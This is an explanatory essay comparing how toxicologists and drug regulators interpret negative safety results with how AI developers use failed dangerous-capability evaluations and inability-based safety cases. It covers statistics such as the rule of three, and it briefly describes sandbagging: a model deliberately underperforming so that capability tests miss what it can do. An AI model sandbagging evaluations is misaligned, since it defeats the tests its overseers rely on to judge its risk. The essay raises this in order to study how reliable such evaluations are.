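# Negative Findings in Toxicology and Drug Safety Testing as Lessons for AI Capability Evaluation

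## What is a negative safety result, and why do AI developers rely on one?

A negative result, also called a null or clean result, means that testers looked for a harm and did not find it. Such results are common in toxicology, the study of how substances harm living things. For example, a company doses rats with a new compound for six months, and a pathologist examines their organs and finds nothing wrong. A regulator then has to decide what the company may do next. Since about 2023, AI developers have faced a similar decision. Before releasing a new model, they test it for abilities that could do severe damage, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. If the model fails at the task, they have to decide how reassuring that failure is.

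### What each stage of drug testing permits

Drug testing starts with cells. The US Food and Drug Administration's *M3(R2) Nonclinical Safety Studies for the Conduct of Human Clinical Trials* (2010), nonbinding guidance harmonised with regulators in Europe and Japan, sets out which laboratory results support which human trials. For genetic damage, a negative result on a gene mutation test is generally enough to support trials in which each volunteer takes a single dose. Trials with repeated doses call for a second test, which looks for chromosome damage in a mammalian system. The company should finish the full set of tests before phase 2, the first trials in larger groups of patients. A positive finding leads to an assessment, and possibly more tests, of whether people should go on taking the drug, but it does not end the drug's development.

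Before a human trial of up to six months, the company doses two mammalian species, one of them not a rodent, for at least as long as the trial will last. Two weeks of clean animal results, for example, support a trial of up to two weeks. A trial longer than six months needs six months of data in rodents and, as a rule, nine in the other species. The most important figure for choosing the first human dose is the no-observed-adverse-effect level (NOAEL), the highest tested dose at which a study found no significant adverse effect. If a drug needs cancer studies, the company normally submits them with its application to sell the drug, after trial volunteers have already taken it, unless there was a particular reason to worry about cancer earlier.

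An animal study that finds no harm can lead to tighter limits on a human trial than one that finds harm. For one kind of short exploratory trial, FDA recommends that if neither species showed any toxicity, human exposure should not exceed a tenth of what the less exposed species had at the highest dose. If both species showed toxicity, the investigators may look for the highest dose that people can tolerate. This is probably because toxicity at a known dose shows where the danger lies, while a study without any leaves it somewhere above the top dose, at an unknown distance. Similarly, before large trials in the United States, a company that stopped its animal doses at 50 times the human exposure should generally have seen toxicity severe enough to limit the dose in at least one species. If it has not, the guidance usually recommends another study of a month or more.

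FDA's *Step 3*, a public guide to clinical research, describes how human trials then expand in phases. Phase 1 gives the drug to between 20 and 100 people for several months to look for acute side effects and find the dose the body can tolerate. If nothing alarming turns up, phase 2 tests it in up to several hundred patients for as long as two years, and phase 3 in 300 to 3,000 for one to four years. Phase 3 supplies most of the safety data, since the smaller trials may have missed less common side effects. But phase 3 will also miss a harm that is rare enough. Biotility, at the University of Florida, calls it impossible to have complete safety information at the time of approval, so the regulator keeps monitoring drugs after they go on sale.

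The maker of an industrial chemical usually tests it on cells and animals but not in human trials, so the first people exposed to it in significant numbers are workers and customers.

### Hazard, risk and capability

Toxicologists distinguish hazard from risk. Hazard is whether a substance can cause a given harm at all, and risk is how likely and how bad that harm is under real conditions of use. Botulinum toxin is an extreme hazard because it is among the most poisonous substances known, but doctors routinely inject it in minute amounts that pose only a small risk to the patient.

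The AI literature also distinguishes hazard from risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines a hazard as an event or activity with the potential to cause harm, and risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. A model's capability falls under hazard. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing language models, treats dangerous capability as only a potential for harm, because realised harm also depends on where the model runs, what the user intends and what filters apply to the model's output before it reaches the user. A model that can write working attack code poses far more risk on a public download site than on an isolated server, though the hazard is the same.

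A dangerous capability evaluation tests the hazard, meaning whether the model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm. Some evaluations are sets of automatically scored questions or tasks. In others, called red-teaming, experts act as adversaries and try to get the model to behave dangerously. An uplift study compares how well people do a task with and without the model.

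Developers compare test results with capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous capability at which they commit to stronger safeguards. In the version of OpenAI's framework that Bengio and colleagues summarise, a model reaches the "High" level if it could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and OpenAI then requires security controls and safeguards. At "Critical", where the model could open up new pathways, OpenAI halts further development until stricter standards are in place. A model that tests below every threshold can be released without the extra measures. Developers therefore have a commercial interest in a negative result, which is some reason to examine it closely.

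### From "could not do it" to "acceptable to release"

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a particular setting. Industries such as nuclear power and aviation have long used them. In the simplest kind for AI, the inability argument, developers argue that the system is safe because it could not cause the harm even without safeguards. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) worked through an example for cyberattacks in *Safety case template for frontier AI*.

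1. The top claim is that the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk.
2. The developer breaks this into risk models, each with an attacker, a route to harm and a target. In one of them the AI lets a technical non-expert find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure as effectively as a cybersecurity apprentice. The developer chooses the easiest scenarios, on the reasoning that a model which cannot enable these is unlikely to enable harder ones.
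3. Each risk model yields proxy tasks, which stand in for the real attack. These include capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver has to defeat the security of a practice system to find hidden information.
4. Testers run the model on the tasks, alone or with people using it. If non-experts with the model still fall short of the apprentice level, that finding supports the claim about the risk model, which in turn supports the claim at the top.

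Each of these steps depends on a further condition. The list of scenarios must be complete enough, and the proxy tasks must resemble the real thing. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, add three more conditions. The testers' elicitation (the prompting, tools, training and effort they use to bring out the most a model can do) must be reliable, the model must stay incapable for as long as it is in use, and the red team must be about as good at finding harmful strategies as the users will be. They expect the last condition to be a problem, because testers are unlikely to think of everything. For attacks unlike any seen before, Goemans and colleagues rely on monitoring after release instead of testing.

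Developers relied on the inability argument partly because it requires little knowledge of the world outside the laboratory. If the hazard is absent, they don't need to know who the users are or whether the filters work. Clymer and colleagues describe three alternatives, in all of which developers concede more. In a control argument, they accept that the system could do harm and rely on the measures around it. In toxicological terms, this is like claiming that a drum of poison is sealed, whereas an inability argument is like claiming that the compound is not poisonous. In a trustworthiness argument, developers rely on the system behaving well although it could do otherwise, and in a deference argument they rely on the judgment of other, credible AI systems.

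In late 2024, Goemans and colleagues wrote that developers largely relied on inability arguments, stated or unstated. Few expected this to last. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that models would eventually cross the thresholds and that developers would then need a different argument. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, a news article from around the start of 2025, quoted the researcher Buck Shlegeris predicting that "inability arguments will fail over the next year". For biological weapons, he was more or less right. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with added safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop such weapons. Developers still rely on an inability argument whenever they place a model below a threshold and leave off the safeguards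 that the threshold would trigger.

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that testing can show that a model has at least a certain level of ability, but cannot set an upper limit on it. Its best example is a test in which GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, exploited only 5 percent of a set of software flaws. When a different team gave the same model better supporting software, it exploited 71 percent on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts. The paper rejects two premises on which safety cases of that period often depended. One is that a model that does not demonstrate a capability in evaluations likely cannot cause harm using it. The other is that evaluators will have warning of dangerous capabilities because they will observe weaker precursors first.

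*Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) points out that capability evaluations assume the model is doing its best. Unlike a chemical in a toxicology test, a model can deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging.

### How much a negative result is worth

GPT-4 Turbo's 5 percent was close to a false negative, a negative result for something that does cause the harm or have the capability. How often to expect false negatives depends on a few quantities, which are easiest to see in a table. Suppose a laboratory tests 1,000 chemicals to see whether they cause cancer, and 100 of them do. All the numbers are invented.

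| | Test positive | Test negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causes cancer | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Does not cause cancer | 90 | 810 | 900 |

The detection rate, or sensitivity, is the probability that the test finds the harm when it is present, here 70 out of 100, or 70 percent. The 30 it missed are the false negatives. Specificity is the probability that the test is negative when the harm is absent, here 810 out of 900, or 90 percent. Negative predictive value is the share of negative results that are correct, here 810 out of 840, or about 96 percent.

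That last figure makes the test look more informative than it is. Because 90 percent of the chemicals were already harmless, a laboratory that declared every chemical harmless without testing would have been right nine times in ten. The likelihood ratio measures what the test adds. It is the probability of the result if the harm is present, divided by its probability if the harm is absent. For a negative result, this is 30 percent divided by 90 percent, or one third. Multiplying the odds of harm before the test by this ratio gives the odds after it. The odds were 1 to 9 and become 1 to 27, so the chance that a chemical that tests negative causes cancer falls from 10 percent to about 3.6 percent.

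If the test caught only 10 of the 100 carcinogens, a negative result would be equally likely for a carcinogen and a harmless chemical (90 percent each). The ratio would be 1, so the result would not change the odds of harm. If the test caught 95, the ratio would be one eighteenth, and the chance of harm after a negative result would drop to about 0.6 percent.

The best-known saying on the subject, that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence, does not hold for every negative result. Altman and Bland (1995) used it as the title of a paper objecting to doctors who read a trial without a statistically significant difference as proof that two treatments were equal, and to calling such trials "negative" at all. Their main example compared two treatments for bleeding veins in 100 patients, although a calculation had put the number needed at 1,800. The trial's statistical power, meaning the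 probability that a study of a given size yields a significant result if an effect of a stated size exists, was 5 percent. By the usual convention, a trial of two equally good treatments also has a 5 percent chance of a significant result. A negative result was therefore 95 percent likely whether the treatments were equal or differed by the stated amount, which gives a likelihood ratio of 1. The trial's report concluded that the treatments were equally effective, but the saying applies here because the result gave no information about whether a difference of that size existed.

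If the same trial had 90 percent power, the ratio for a negative result would fall to about a tenth, which is fairly good evidence of absence. Burton, writing for Cochrane UK, which promotes the use of medical evidence, describes reviewers who conclude that a treatment does not work, for practical purposes, when trials have included enough patients and found no detectable difference. The saying is therefore too strong as a general rule. A negative result counts more strongly against a harm the more likely the test was to find it. It never reduces the probability of harm to zero, and it counts only against harms of the size the test could have detected.

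Running many weak tests does not make up for their weakness unless someone pools the results. Altman and Bland cite 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs after heart attacks, of which only five found a significant effect. The pooled results showed that the drugs cut deaths by 22 percent, so the other 19 trials had failed to establish a real benefit.

How much a negative result can be trusted depends as much on the prior odds as on the test. If the test from the table were run on 1,000 chemicals, 500 of which cause cancer, it would return 450 correct negatives and 150 false ones, so a quarter of the negative results would be wrong. AI models are becoming more likely to have dangerous capabilities. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, the biochemical misuse capabilities of AI have already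 surpassed PhD-level experts on some benchmarks. A negative result for such a model should be less reassuring than the same result for a much weaker model in 2023, even if the evaluation is equally good.

Researchers disagree about the detection rate of AI evaluations, though both sides could accept the arithmetic above. Barnett and Thiergart hold that there is no principled way to tell whether testers have elicited a model's best performance. If so, nobody can fill in the top row of the table for an AI evaluation, and the likelihood ratio is unknown. Clymer and colleagues are more hopeful. They count a model's failure as strong evidence of inability if testers have trained it directly on examples of the task, at least for the strategies that the examples contain.

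Toxicologists and drug regulators have worked for decades with negative results from tests that can miss real harms, sometimes at a poorly known rate. They have rules for when a study that found no harm counts as evidence, and they calculate what it could have missed. They set limits for human exposure by dividing a dose that caused no visible effect by a safety factor, and they keep looking for harm after approval. The question is which of these practices would help someone decide how far to trust a dangerous capability test that found nothing, and which work only for testing the effects of chemicals on the body.

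## When do regulators say that a chemical probably does not cause cancer?

Regulators seldom say that a chemical probably does not cause cancer. When a test finds no sign of cancer, they first ask whether it could have detected an effect, and they label a negative result from a good study differently from one from a poor study. Much of their evidence comes from one kind of experiment, in which rats and mice are given a chemical for most of their lives.

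### The two-year rodent study

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) assesses pesticides and industrial chemicals. EPA's *Guidelines for Carcinogen Risk Assessment* (2005) describe a standard animal study with at least 50 animals of each sex at each of three doses, and as many in a control group that gets none of the chemical. This requires at least 400 animals per species, or 800 for rats and mice together. The study usually lasts 18 to 24 months, depending on the species.

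Three US government scientists explain the reasons for this design in *Conflicting Views on Chemical Carcinogenesis* (Melnick, Thayer and Bucher, 2007). Researchers should use both sexes of two species because some chemicals affect only one sex, and because an effect found in two species is less likely to be a peculiarity of one. Dosing normally begins when the animals are six weeks old and continues for two years, which is roughly equivalent to starting in early adulthood and continuing for most of a working life in humans. In a longer study, the tumours that old rodents develop anyway could hide the chemical's effect. Groups of 50 animals are unlikely to reveal a small increase in tumours, so toxicologists use high doses, up to about the most the animals can tolerate, to make any effect larger.

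Shortcuts in study design can produce false negatives. Early animal studies of benzene found no cancer, although studies of exposed people had already linked it to leukaemia. Melnick and colleagues recount that these animal studies had too few animals, lacked controls, ended too soon or used too little benzene. Better studies later found tumours at several sites in both rats and mice. Researchers also found no carcinogenic effect when rats inhaled p-dichlorobenzene for 76 weeks and mice for 57 weeks. When others gave it by stomach tube for two years, male rats developed kidney tumours and mice of both sexes developed liver tumours. The route of exposure also differed, so the shorter duration may not fully explain the negative results.

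### "No evidence" and "inadequate study"

The National Toxicology Program, a US government body that runs many of these studies, has used five verdicts since 1983. It gives a separate verdict for male rats, female rats, male mice and female mice, so one chemical can receive several. The National Toxicology Program's *Definition of Carcinogenicity Results* defines them as follows:

- **Clear evidence:** a dose-related increase in malignant tumours, in malignant and benign tumours combined, or a marked increase in benign tumours of a kind that can become malignant.
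- **Some evidence:** an increase related to the chemical, but weaker than "clear evidence" requires.
- **Equivocal evidence:** a marginal increase that the chemical may have caused.
- **No evidence:** no increase in tumours related to the chemical.
- **Inadequate study:** flaws so serious that the study cannot show either the presence or the absence of an effect.

A study with no extra tumours could receive a verdict of "no evidence" or "inadequate", depending on how well the researchers ran it. The early benzene studies would probably count as inadequate. Readers could have taken a "no evidence" verdict as a reason to doubt the human data.

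Even a finding of "no evidence" applies only to one experiment. The programme warns that negative results "do not necessarily mean that a chemical is not a carcinogen", because each experiment covers a limited set of conditions. It gives no such warning about positive results, which it takes to show that the chemical causes cancer in laboratory animals under the conditions of the study and could be a hazard to people.

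Reviewers of human studies now make a similar check. The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, calls a study informative if it would probably detect a real link between exposure and cancer. IARC's *Report of the Advisory Group to Recommend an Update to the Preamble* (2019) lists the requirements, including enough people, enough time between exposure and diagnosis, and a large enough difference in exposure between the groups. The National Toxicology Program's *NTP Report on Carcinogens Handbook on Methods for Conducting Cancer Hazard Evaluations* (2025) makes assessing informativeness a separate step before reviewers weigh the evidence.

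### What earns "not likely to be carcinogenic to humans"

EPA judges all the evidence on a chemical together. Its 2005 guidelines have five descriptors, which the National Research Council's *Health Risks from Dioxin and Related Compounds* (2006) reprints in an appendix.

| EPA descriptor | Evidence that can earn it |
|---|---|
| Carcinogenic to humans | Convincing human studies showing that exposure causes cancer |
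| Likely to be carcinogenic to humans | Tumours in more than one species, sex, strain, site or exposure route |
| Suggestive evidence of carcinogenic potential | A single positive result among negative studies in other species |
| Inadequate information to assess carcinogenic potential | Little or no data, conflicting studies, or weak negative results |
| Not likely to be carcinogenic to humans | Data robust enough to decide that there is no basis for concern about a human hazard |

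EPA gives four examples of data that can support "not likely":

1. Well-designed and well-conducted studies show no carcinogenic effect in both sexes of at least two appropriate animal species, and no other animal or human data suggest a potential for cancer.
2. Convincing and extensive experiments show that the only cancers found in animals are not relevant to humans.
3. Convincing evidence shows that the chemical is unlikely to cause cancer by a particular route of exposure, such as through the skin.
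4. Convincing evidence shows that it is unlikely to cause cancer below a defined dose range.

The "not likely" descriptor applies only to the circumstances that the data support. A chemical can be "carcinogenic to humans" by one route of exposure and "not likely" by another if the body does not absorb it by the second route.

EPA puts chemicals whose negative results are too weak for "not likely" under "inadequate information", together with chemicals that nobody has studied. A weak study would probably come out negative whether or not the chemical causes cancer, so the result has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and the regulator learns little from it. A more favourable label would also reward companies for running small studies. One common weakness is a top dose too low to have any toxic effect. EPA can still use such a study to help show the range of doses in which cancer might appear.

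A negative study in one species doesn't cancel a positive one in another. The EPA treats evidence as conflicting only when studies of equal quality in the same sex and strain disagree. If mice develop tumours and rats do not, the EPA can still classify the evidence as "suggestive", or even the chemical as "likely" to cause cancer.

EPA does classify some chemicals as not likely to cause cancer. In its list of evaluated pesticides, EPA (2026) classifies the weedkiller atrazine as "not likely" (a decision from 2000) and puts azafenidin under a heading for inadequate data (1999). Both decisions predate the 2005 guidelines, so they show that the agency already distinguished the two verdicts, but they don't show how it applies the current criteria.

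### When a study of people finds nothing

A negative study of people avoids reasoning from rats to humans, but EPA says that such results alone generally do not prove that a chemical is harmless. The study may have had too few people, poor estimates of exposure or too short a follow-up, since cancer can take 20 years or more to appear. If researchers put exposed workers in the unexposed group by mistake, the difference between the groups shrinks and a real effect becomes harder to see.

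EPA lets a good negative study limit the estimate of danger. Suppose researchers would expect 50 cancers among a group of workers if the chemical had no effect, and they find exactly 50. The usual 95 percent confidence interval would still include an increase of up to about 32 percent, so the study cannot rule out a small increase, but it is strong evidence against a doubling at the doses those workers received. If animal data suggest that the chemical could cause cancer, EPA can use such a study to help set an upper limit on the human dose of concern. The study can also support the view that the animal tumours do not predict human cancer, if there is also compelling evidence about how the chemical acts.

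### The group with one member

IARC used to have a category, Group 4, for agents that were "probably not carcinogenic to humans". Of the 998 agents IARC listed in volumes 1 to 117 of its evaluations, 505 were in Group 3, "not classifiable", and only caprolactam, which is used to make nylon 6, was in Group 4.

Even the evidence on caprolactam was incomplete and mixed. The evaluation on IPCS INCHEM, an online collection of chemical safety documents, reports no human cancer studies. The animal evidence suggested that the chemical does not cause cancer, but it had damaged chromosomes in human white blood cells in the laboratory.

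In November 2018, IARC's advisers recommended merging Group 4 into Group 3 because they thought the public misunderstood Group 4. IARC reviews an agent only if people are exposed to it and there is already some evidence or suspicion that it causes cancer. A definitive negative verdict from human studies would require assurance that the studies had covered every susceptible population, exposure and type of cancer. The advisers called such assurances "nearly impossible to obtain".

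IARC (2019) then adopted rules that have no Group 4. Under these rules, Group 3 often means that an agent's potential to cause cancer is unknown, and it does not mean that the agent is safe. Reviewers may add a sentence describing an agent as well studied and without evidence of carcinogenic activity if the evidence points to a lack of carcinogenicity in both humans and animals, or in animals, supported by strong negative evidence from laboratory tests relevant to human cancer. For animals alone, "evidence suggesting lack of carcinogenicity" requires well-conducted studies in both sexes of at least two species. By contrast, two independent studies in one species can be enough for "sufficient evidence" that an agent causes cancer in animals.

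A drawback of the merger is that a chemical with a long record of negative results now shares a label with one that hardly anybody has tested. In *An approximated one-quarter of IARC Group 3 (unclassifiable) chemicals fit more appropriately into Group 4*, Smith and Perfetti (2019) estimated from a random sample that about a quarter of Group 3 chemicals belonged in Group 4, which IARC was abolishing. If they are right, Group 4 was almost empty partly because reviewers were reluctant to use it. ChemRadar's *Update the IARC Carcinogen List to the July 2026 Latest Version!* (2026) gives 498 agents in Group 3 and lists no Group 4. The optional sentence is a reasonable remedy, but a reader who looks only at the group number will miss it.

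### Replacing the rat study with an argument

Drug regulators have recently become more willing to accept a negative conclusion without a two-year rat study. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which regulators and drug companies agree on common guidelines, revised its cancer testing guideline in August 2022. The new text, in the European Medicines Agency's *ICH guideline S1B(R1) on testing for carcinogenicity of pharmaceuticals* (2022), allows a company to argue from its other evidence that a drug's potential to cause cancer in humans is likely, unlikely or uncertain. If it is likely or unlikely, the rat study would add nothing, and the company can ask the regulator to agree that it may skip the study. If it is uncertain, running the study remains the most appropriate strategy.

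The argument draws on six kinds of evidence:

- what the drug's intended target does in the body, and whether similar drugs have caused cancer
- whether the drug also acts on unintended targets, such as hormone receptors
- tissue changes in earlier animal studies, especially the six-month rat study
- signs of disturbed hormones
- tests for genetic damage
- effects on the immune system

A drug with a new kind of target can also qualify, but the company needs more evidence to make up for the lack of precedent. The plan usually still includes a mouse study, which can be a short one in genetically modified mice.

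Before adopting this approach, the regulators tested it on 45 drugs. For each drug, the company submitted a written prediction and up to five regulatory authorities judged it, all before the rat results were known. For 12 drugs, at least one authority agreed with the company that cancer was unlikely in both rats and humans. Nine of these 12 rat studies were negative, two were equivocal and one was positive. The rate of positive studies was therefore 8 percent in this group, compared with 29 percent (13 of 45) across all the drugs. If equivocal results count as not positive, the likelihood ratio, as described in the previous section, was about 0.2. This is useful evidence, though 12 cases are very few and the companies chose which drugs to submit. The test also measured tumours in rats, so it provides little direct evidence about cancer in people.

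In the one clear miss, rats developed uterine cancer at doses not far above human exposure. The six-month study had already found enlarged uteruses, but neither the company nor the regulators recognised this as a warning sign.

Companies were more confident than regulators. They proposed that 31 of the 45 drugs did not need a rat study because the human risk was low. All the authorities involved agreed on only 12 of the 31 and unanimously rejected the argument for seven. Three of those seven later produced positive or equivocal results. Outside reviewers who could say "uncertain" therefore flagged three drugs that the companies wanted to exempt, but they also wanted rat studies for four drugs that came out negative.

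### Sorting AI results by the same verdicts

AI developers report their dangerous capability evaluations in system cards, which they publish alongside new models. A statement in a system card that a model "did not reach the threshold" for helping with cyberattacks could correspond to three different verdicts from the National Toxicology Program. If the testers made a serious effort to bring out the model's abilities and it still failed, the verdict would be "no evidence". If it did slightly better than a harmless older model, but by a margin that could be chance, "equivocal" would fit. If the testers gave it poor tools or too little time, the study would be "inadequate". The reader cannot tell which verdict fits without knowing how the testers ran the evaluation.

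Toxicologists can check a rodent study against an agreed minimum number of animals and length of dosing, but AI testers have no comparable minimum for eliciting a model's abilities. An inadequate AI evaluation is therefore harder to recognise from its description. The first test of GPT-4 Turbo on software flaws, for example, underestimated what the model could do, but this became clear only when another team gave the model better supporting software.

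OpenAI's capability levels, as Bengio and colleagues summarise them, do not distinguish between a model that stays below "High" because it failed a demanding test and one that stays there because the test was too weak to detect the capability. The second case would need an extra label.

The companies that added safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out help with biological weapons reached a conclusion closer to EPA's category of "inadequate information". This was more candid than calling the models incapable. But "could not rule out" can mean either that the test gave a borderline result or that it was unsuitable for the question. Repeating the test with more participants may help if the result was borderline, but it will not fix an unsuitable test.

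### What AI lacks for a "not likely" verdict

AI developers could easily copy EPA's practice of limiting a verdict to particular circumstances. A developer could write that a model is unlikely to enable a certain attack when users reach it through a chat window, without extra tools and with a fixed number of attempts. The verdict would no longer apply if any of these conditions changed. Such a verdict would mean little for a model that anyone can download, because users can give it whatever tools they like.

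The other grounds for "not likely" are harder to satisfy, partly because they depend on knowledge of mechanism. IARC uses a list of ten key characteristics of carcinogens, such as damaging DNA, suppressing the immune system or causing chronic inflammation. Researchers compiled it by looking for properties that known human carcinogens share. The list may change, and a chemical that shows none of the ten may still cause cancer. IARC counts negative laboratory findings among the usual reasons for calling mechanistic evidence inadequate. But toxicologists can use the list to decide what to look for besides tumours, and knowledge of mechanism sometimes lets them explain why a tumour seen in rats would not occur in people.

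AI researchers have no accepted list of this kind. They don't know of a set of internal features shared by every model capable of designing a weapon, so they cannot check a model for those features and count their absence as evidence. Precedent is also less useful for AI models than for drugs. A new drug in a familiar class acts on the same target as its predecessors, so their clean records are evidence about the new drug. But developers build a new AI model to do things that its predecessor could not, so the predecessor's failures are a poor guide to what the new model can do.

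AI testing also lacks a second test system that is independent in the way that rats and mice partly are. Surveys behind the European Medicines Agency's text found that about twice as many drugs caused tumours only in rats as only in mice, so each species catches some effects that the other misses. Automated tasks, red-teaming and uplift studies all depend on somebody bringing out the abilities of the same model. If the model is sandbagging, or an ability appears only with a technique that nobody has thought of, all three may miss it for the same reason. An uplift study probably comes nearest to a second species, because the participants bring their own ways of using the model.

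How much a second negative result adds depends heavily on how independent the two tests are. If each test misses 30 percent of dangerous models and their misses are unrelated, both will miss only 9 percent. If they miss the same models, both will miss 30 percent, and the second negative result adds no information.

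## How large a risk can a clean test leave undetected?

The size of the risk a clean test can miss depends mainly on how many cases it includes. If a drug harms one patient in ten, a trial with 100 patients is almost certain to reveal it. If the drug harms one patient in a thousand, the same trial will find nothing about 90 percent of the time. A clean result therefore rules out only high rates of harm, and a short formula gives the cutoff.

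### The largest rate that zero events allow

Suppose every patient in a trial has the same unknown probability p of suffering a harm, and one patient's outcome does not affect another's. Each patient escapes with probability 1 − p, so all n patients escape with probability (1 − p)^n. The higher the harm rate, the less likely a clean trial becomes. By convention, statisticians stop treating a rate as plausible once it would make the clean trial less than 5 percent likely. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the upper bound:

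p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If none of 50 patients in a trial has a given adverse effect, the one-sided 95 percent upper confidence limit on its true rate is 5.8 percent. If the true rate were any higher, fewer than one such trial in 20 would be clean. The probability that the true rate is below 5.8 percent also depends on how likely the various rates were before the trial, so it is not necessarily 95 percent.

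For small p, the bound is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to remember it whenever they read of a complication rate of zero, and recommended it for samples of more than 30. They credited the formula to Hanley, who had published it with Lippman-Hand in 1983.

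| Trials without an event | Exact upper bound | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 6% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 1,500 | 0.20% | 0.20% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.03% |

Treating zero events as a zero rate can lead to large errors. *The First Positive*, a paper on medical screening, considers a condition that affects one person in 250,000 and a test with no false alarms in 13,000. If the false alarm rate is zero, everyone who tests positive has the condition. If the rate is one in 13,000, fewer than 5 percent of those who test positive have it.

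But the upper bound is also a poor estimate of the rate. Suppose an old drug causes liver failure in one patient in 1,000, and a new drug has caused none in 300. The bound for the new drug is 1 percent, so comparing the two figures directly would make the new drug look ten times worse. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug safety methods, reports that regulators tell companies to use the rule of three to assign a frequency to a side effect discovered only after approval, and that the result can be higher than the true frequency. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that such attempts to be conservative can backfire in later decisions, and recommends that analysts state what they already knew and combine it with the data. Analysts who claim no prior knowledge must still choose how to represent that ignorance,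 and two common choices give expected harm rates of 1.9 percent and 1.0 percent after 50 clean trials.

The formula also assumes that the testers would notice any harm that occurred. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, therefore recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, as well as how many patients they studied and for how long. In one rat study of benzophenone, a chemical that Melnick and colleagues discuss, the increase in kidney tumours became significant only after pathologists examined extra sections of the kidneys.

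### What 50 rats can show

If none of the 50 animals in one dose group of the standard rodent study develops a tumour, the true tumour rate at that dose could still be as high as 5.8 percent, or about one animal in 17.

Toxicologists also compare the dosed animals with the control group. EPA recommends a trend test, which checks whether tumours become more common as the dose rises, and a pairwise test, which checks whether one dose group has more of them than the controls. In both, a result usually counts as significant if chance alone would produce it less than 5 percent of the time. EPA calls the choice of this threshold a policy decision, because a stricter one means fewer false alarms but more missed carcinogens.

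The pairwise test is easy to work through when no control animal has a tumour. Suppose five of the 50 dosed animals do. If the chemical had no effect, those five tumours would have been equally likely to appear in any of the 100 animals, and the probability that all five landed in the dosed group is

50/100 × 49/99 × 48/98 × 47/97 × 46/96 = 2.8 percent.

With four tumours the p-value is 5.9 percent, which is not significant. The study therefore needs at least five tumours in 50 animals to count as positive, and the binomial distribution gives the chance of seeing that many.

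| True tumour rate in dosed animals | Chance of a significant result |
|---|---|
| 1% | about 0.01% |
| 5% | 10% |
| 10% | 57% |
| 15% | 89% |
| 20% | 98% |

A chemical that gives cancer to one animal in 20 would therefore pass this comparison nine times out of ten. A full study makes four such comparisons, one for each sex of rats and mice. If the chemical caused the same 5 percent rate in all four groups, at least one comparison would be significant about 35 percent of the time. More comparisons also produce more false alarms. EPA cites Haseman's analysis of typical studies in both sexes of two species, which found that a harmless chemical would produce at least one significant increase in 7 to 8 percent of studies, even under a strict rule with a 1 percent standard for common tumours and 5 percent for rare ones.

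The table understates the risk that a test can miss when tumours are common, because it assumes that the controls have none. If five of the 50 controls have tumours, 13 of the dosed animals must have them before the difference is significant. The table also understates the risk for tumours that develop late, because some animals die before they could develop one. *Scientific Considerations for Evaluating Cancer Bioassays Conducted by the Ramazzini Institute* (Gift, Caldwell and colleagues, 2013) cites testing guidelines under which at least 25 percent of the rats in a group should survive to 24 months. A group that only just met this standard would have 13 of its 50 rats left, and finding no tumours in 13 rats does not rule out a rate of up to 21 percent.

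Larger groups would help, but they would have to be much larger. Toxicologists would need about 500 animals in each group to have about the same chance of catching a 1 percent rate as 50 animals have of catching a 10 percent rate. Melnick and colleagues estimate that a study using only low doses would need several hundred to several thousand animals per group. Testing at high doses lets toxicologists use smaller groups.

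Toxicologists can also compare a result with data from earlier studies. In a study of anthraquinone, two of 49 dosed female rats developed bladder tumours, which was not a significant increase by the usual statistical test. But in earlier studies, only about one undosed rat in 1,000 had developed this tumour. At that rate, two or more cases among 49 animals would occur by chance about once in 900 studies. The dosed rats also showed slightly more of the abnormal growth in the bladder lining that can precede a tumour. Toxicologists still concluded that anthraquinone had caused the tumours.

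### Asking for a bound instead of a non-significant difference

In the rodent example, four tumours in 50 animals against none in the controls would not be statistically significant, so a regulator who checked only for significance would treat the study as negative. But the upper bound on the tumour rate, calculated in the same way as for zero events, would be about 17 percent, which means the study would rule out only rates higher than that.

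Drug regulators address the second question in at least two ways. The simpler one is to require a minimum number of patients. ICH's *Population Exposure* (1995) sets out what regulators expect for drugs intended for long-term use in conditions that are not life-threatening. About 1,500 people should have taken the drug before approval. Between 300 and 600 should have taken it for six months, which is usually enough to detect delayed side effects that occur in roughly 0.5 to 5 percent of patients. At least 100 should have taken it for a year. If none of those 100 has a serious side effect, ICH regards this as reasonable assurance that the one-year rate is no more than 3 percent, as the rule of three implies.

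A 3 percent rate of serious harm would be unacceptable in, say, a hay fever tablet, so testing 100 patients offers weak protection on its own. ICH chose the number partly for practical reasons and partly because most side effects first appear within a few months. It also lists cases that call for more patients, such as a drug with a small benefit, or one that might cause late-developing harm, judging by animal results or chemically related drugs.

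ICH says it does not expect trials before approval to characterise side effects that occur in fewer than one patient in 1,000. A side effect at exactly that rate would be absent from 22 percent of trial programmes with 1,500 patients each. A side effect that occurs in one patient in 10,000 would be absent from 86 percent of them, although it would harm about 100 people if a million took the drug.

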